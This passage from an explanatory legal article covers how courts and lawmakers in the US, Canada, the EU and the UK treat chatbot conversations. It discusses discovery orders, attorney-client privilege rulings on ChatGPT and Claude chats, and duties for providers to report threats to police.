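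District Judge Stein agreed with the first order. OpenAI had compared its users to people whose phone calls were wiretapped, but Stein answered that ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, as Mondaq reports. In his reasoning, Stein gave little weight to the fact that users who chose to share their conversations with OpenAI did not choose to share them with a newspaper's lawyers.

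The civil orders affect many more people than police requests for content, but probably affect most of them much less. A user whose chats are among 20 million logs released with names removed may never be harmed by the release. A police request for content concerns a known suspect and could put that person in prison.

### Are chats with a chatbot privileged?

A legal privilege lets someone keep a conversation out of evidence even if it's relevant. US courts recognise one for conversations with a lawyer, and federal courts have recognised one for conversations with a psychotherapist since 1996. There is no separate privilege for conversations with a chatbot, so courts have to decide whether an existing protection can cover them.

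In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff of New York ruled in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Claude. The defendant, an executive charged with fraud, had used Claude on his own initiative to work on his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the executive could not reasonably expect confidentiality, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities. The separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply either, because no lawyer had asked for the material.

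A Michigan court was more protective the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff, who was representing herself in an employment dispute, had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The court protected her ChatGPT material as preparation for litigation, and treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person she had revealed it to.

The two decisions can be reconciled because the Michigan plaintiff was doing work that a lawyer would otherwise have done, while the New York executive had lawyers and acted without their instructions. Neither decision helps someone who confesses a crime to a chatbot for personal reasons rather than to prepare a legal case. Because Rakoff relied on the privacy policy, a provider that reserves the right to report users may also weaken those users' claim to confidentiality in court.

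### Canada

Canadian law, like American law, requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material they learn of but does not require them to search for it. The federal privacy statute for businesses, PIPEDA, also lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. A company that relies on this exception must promptly notify the person whose information it disclosed, in writing, if that person is alive. This notice would give a wrongly reported user a chance to object, but a company that reports a suspected crime may be able to use a different exception that does not require notice.

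Federal and provincial privacy authorities have found that OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, according to a BetaKit headline accompanying McLauchlan's article.

After the shooting, Ottawa and OpenAI discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged chats and decide whether to notify the police, according to Giansante. This would take the decision away from a company with an interest in the result, but more strangers would read the chats. Two local chambers of commerce asked for a ban on AI tools for children under 16, which would not have applied to the shooter in the months before the attack.

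The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* has progressed furthest. It describes duties for chatbot services to limit harmful content, handle crises and prevent harmful behaviour by the chatbot, including encouraging violence, posing as a licensed professional, and using manipulation to build an attachment that may cut the user off from other people. Users would also be able to flag a failure to deal with a crisis, and the provider would have to confirm receipt.

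The bill would not require a chatbot company to notify the police. Section 58 would require it to disclose its criteria and processes for notifying them, "if any exist", in the words of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. A company with no such criteria could apparently comply by disclosing that it had none. OpenAI had a threshold for notifying the police in June 2025, so under this section it could have described the threshold, applied it, and still decided not to call.

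The Justice Centre, a civil-liberties group, objects that companies will read the section as encouragement to report more, which would give the police private chats they would otherwise need a judge's permission to get. That seems a real risk, but disclosure would also let outsiders compare companies' thresholds for the first time. The bill's parallel section for social media would require companies to report how many times they notified the police and which forces they contacted, but would keep the circumstances of each notification out of the public version.

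Parliament has not passed the bill. The Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), which criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. Even after the bill passes, much of it would have no practical effect until those regulations exist. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, MediaPolicy.ca, 2026). A companion bill, C-36, would make the same new commission responsible for private-sector privacy, so one body would have to weigh the demands for monitoring against the objections to it.

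### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law already requires some online services to report threats, under a broader test than OpenAI's own. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. They must promptly inform the authorities if they become aware of information that makes them suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The threat doesn't have to be imminent.

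Article 8 of the same law forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, so the reporting duty depends on what the company happens to learn. It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT counts as a hosting service. Saved chats fit the definition fairly well, but newly generated answers fit it less well. OpenAI publishes yearly transparency reports under the Act, which suggests it accepts that the Act covers at least part of its service. If saved chats count, the suspicions of OpenAI's reviewers might have been enough to require a report in June 2025 had the Tumbler Ridge shooter lived in France.

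Since August 18, 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have also let a prosecutor or judge in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. These rules cover services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, so whether they apply to chatbots is open to the same kind of argument.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where users can encounter one another's content. A private conversation with a chatbot that doesn't search the web can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Those duties concern what a chatbot produces and how the provider reduces the risk, not whether the provider reports a user who makes threats.

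British law does not generally require people to report a planned crime, but terrorism is an exception. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it is an offence to fail to disclose, without a reasonable excuse, information that you know or believe might help to prevent an act of terrorism. A reviewer in London who read a user's plan for an attack could therefore have a personal duty to tell the police if the motive was political or religious, but not if it was a private grudge.
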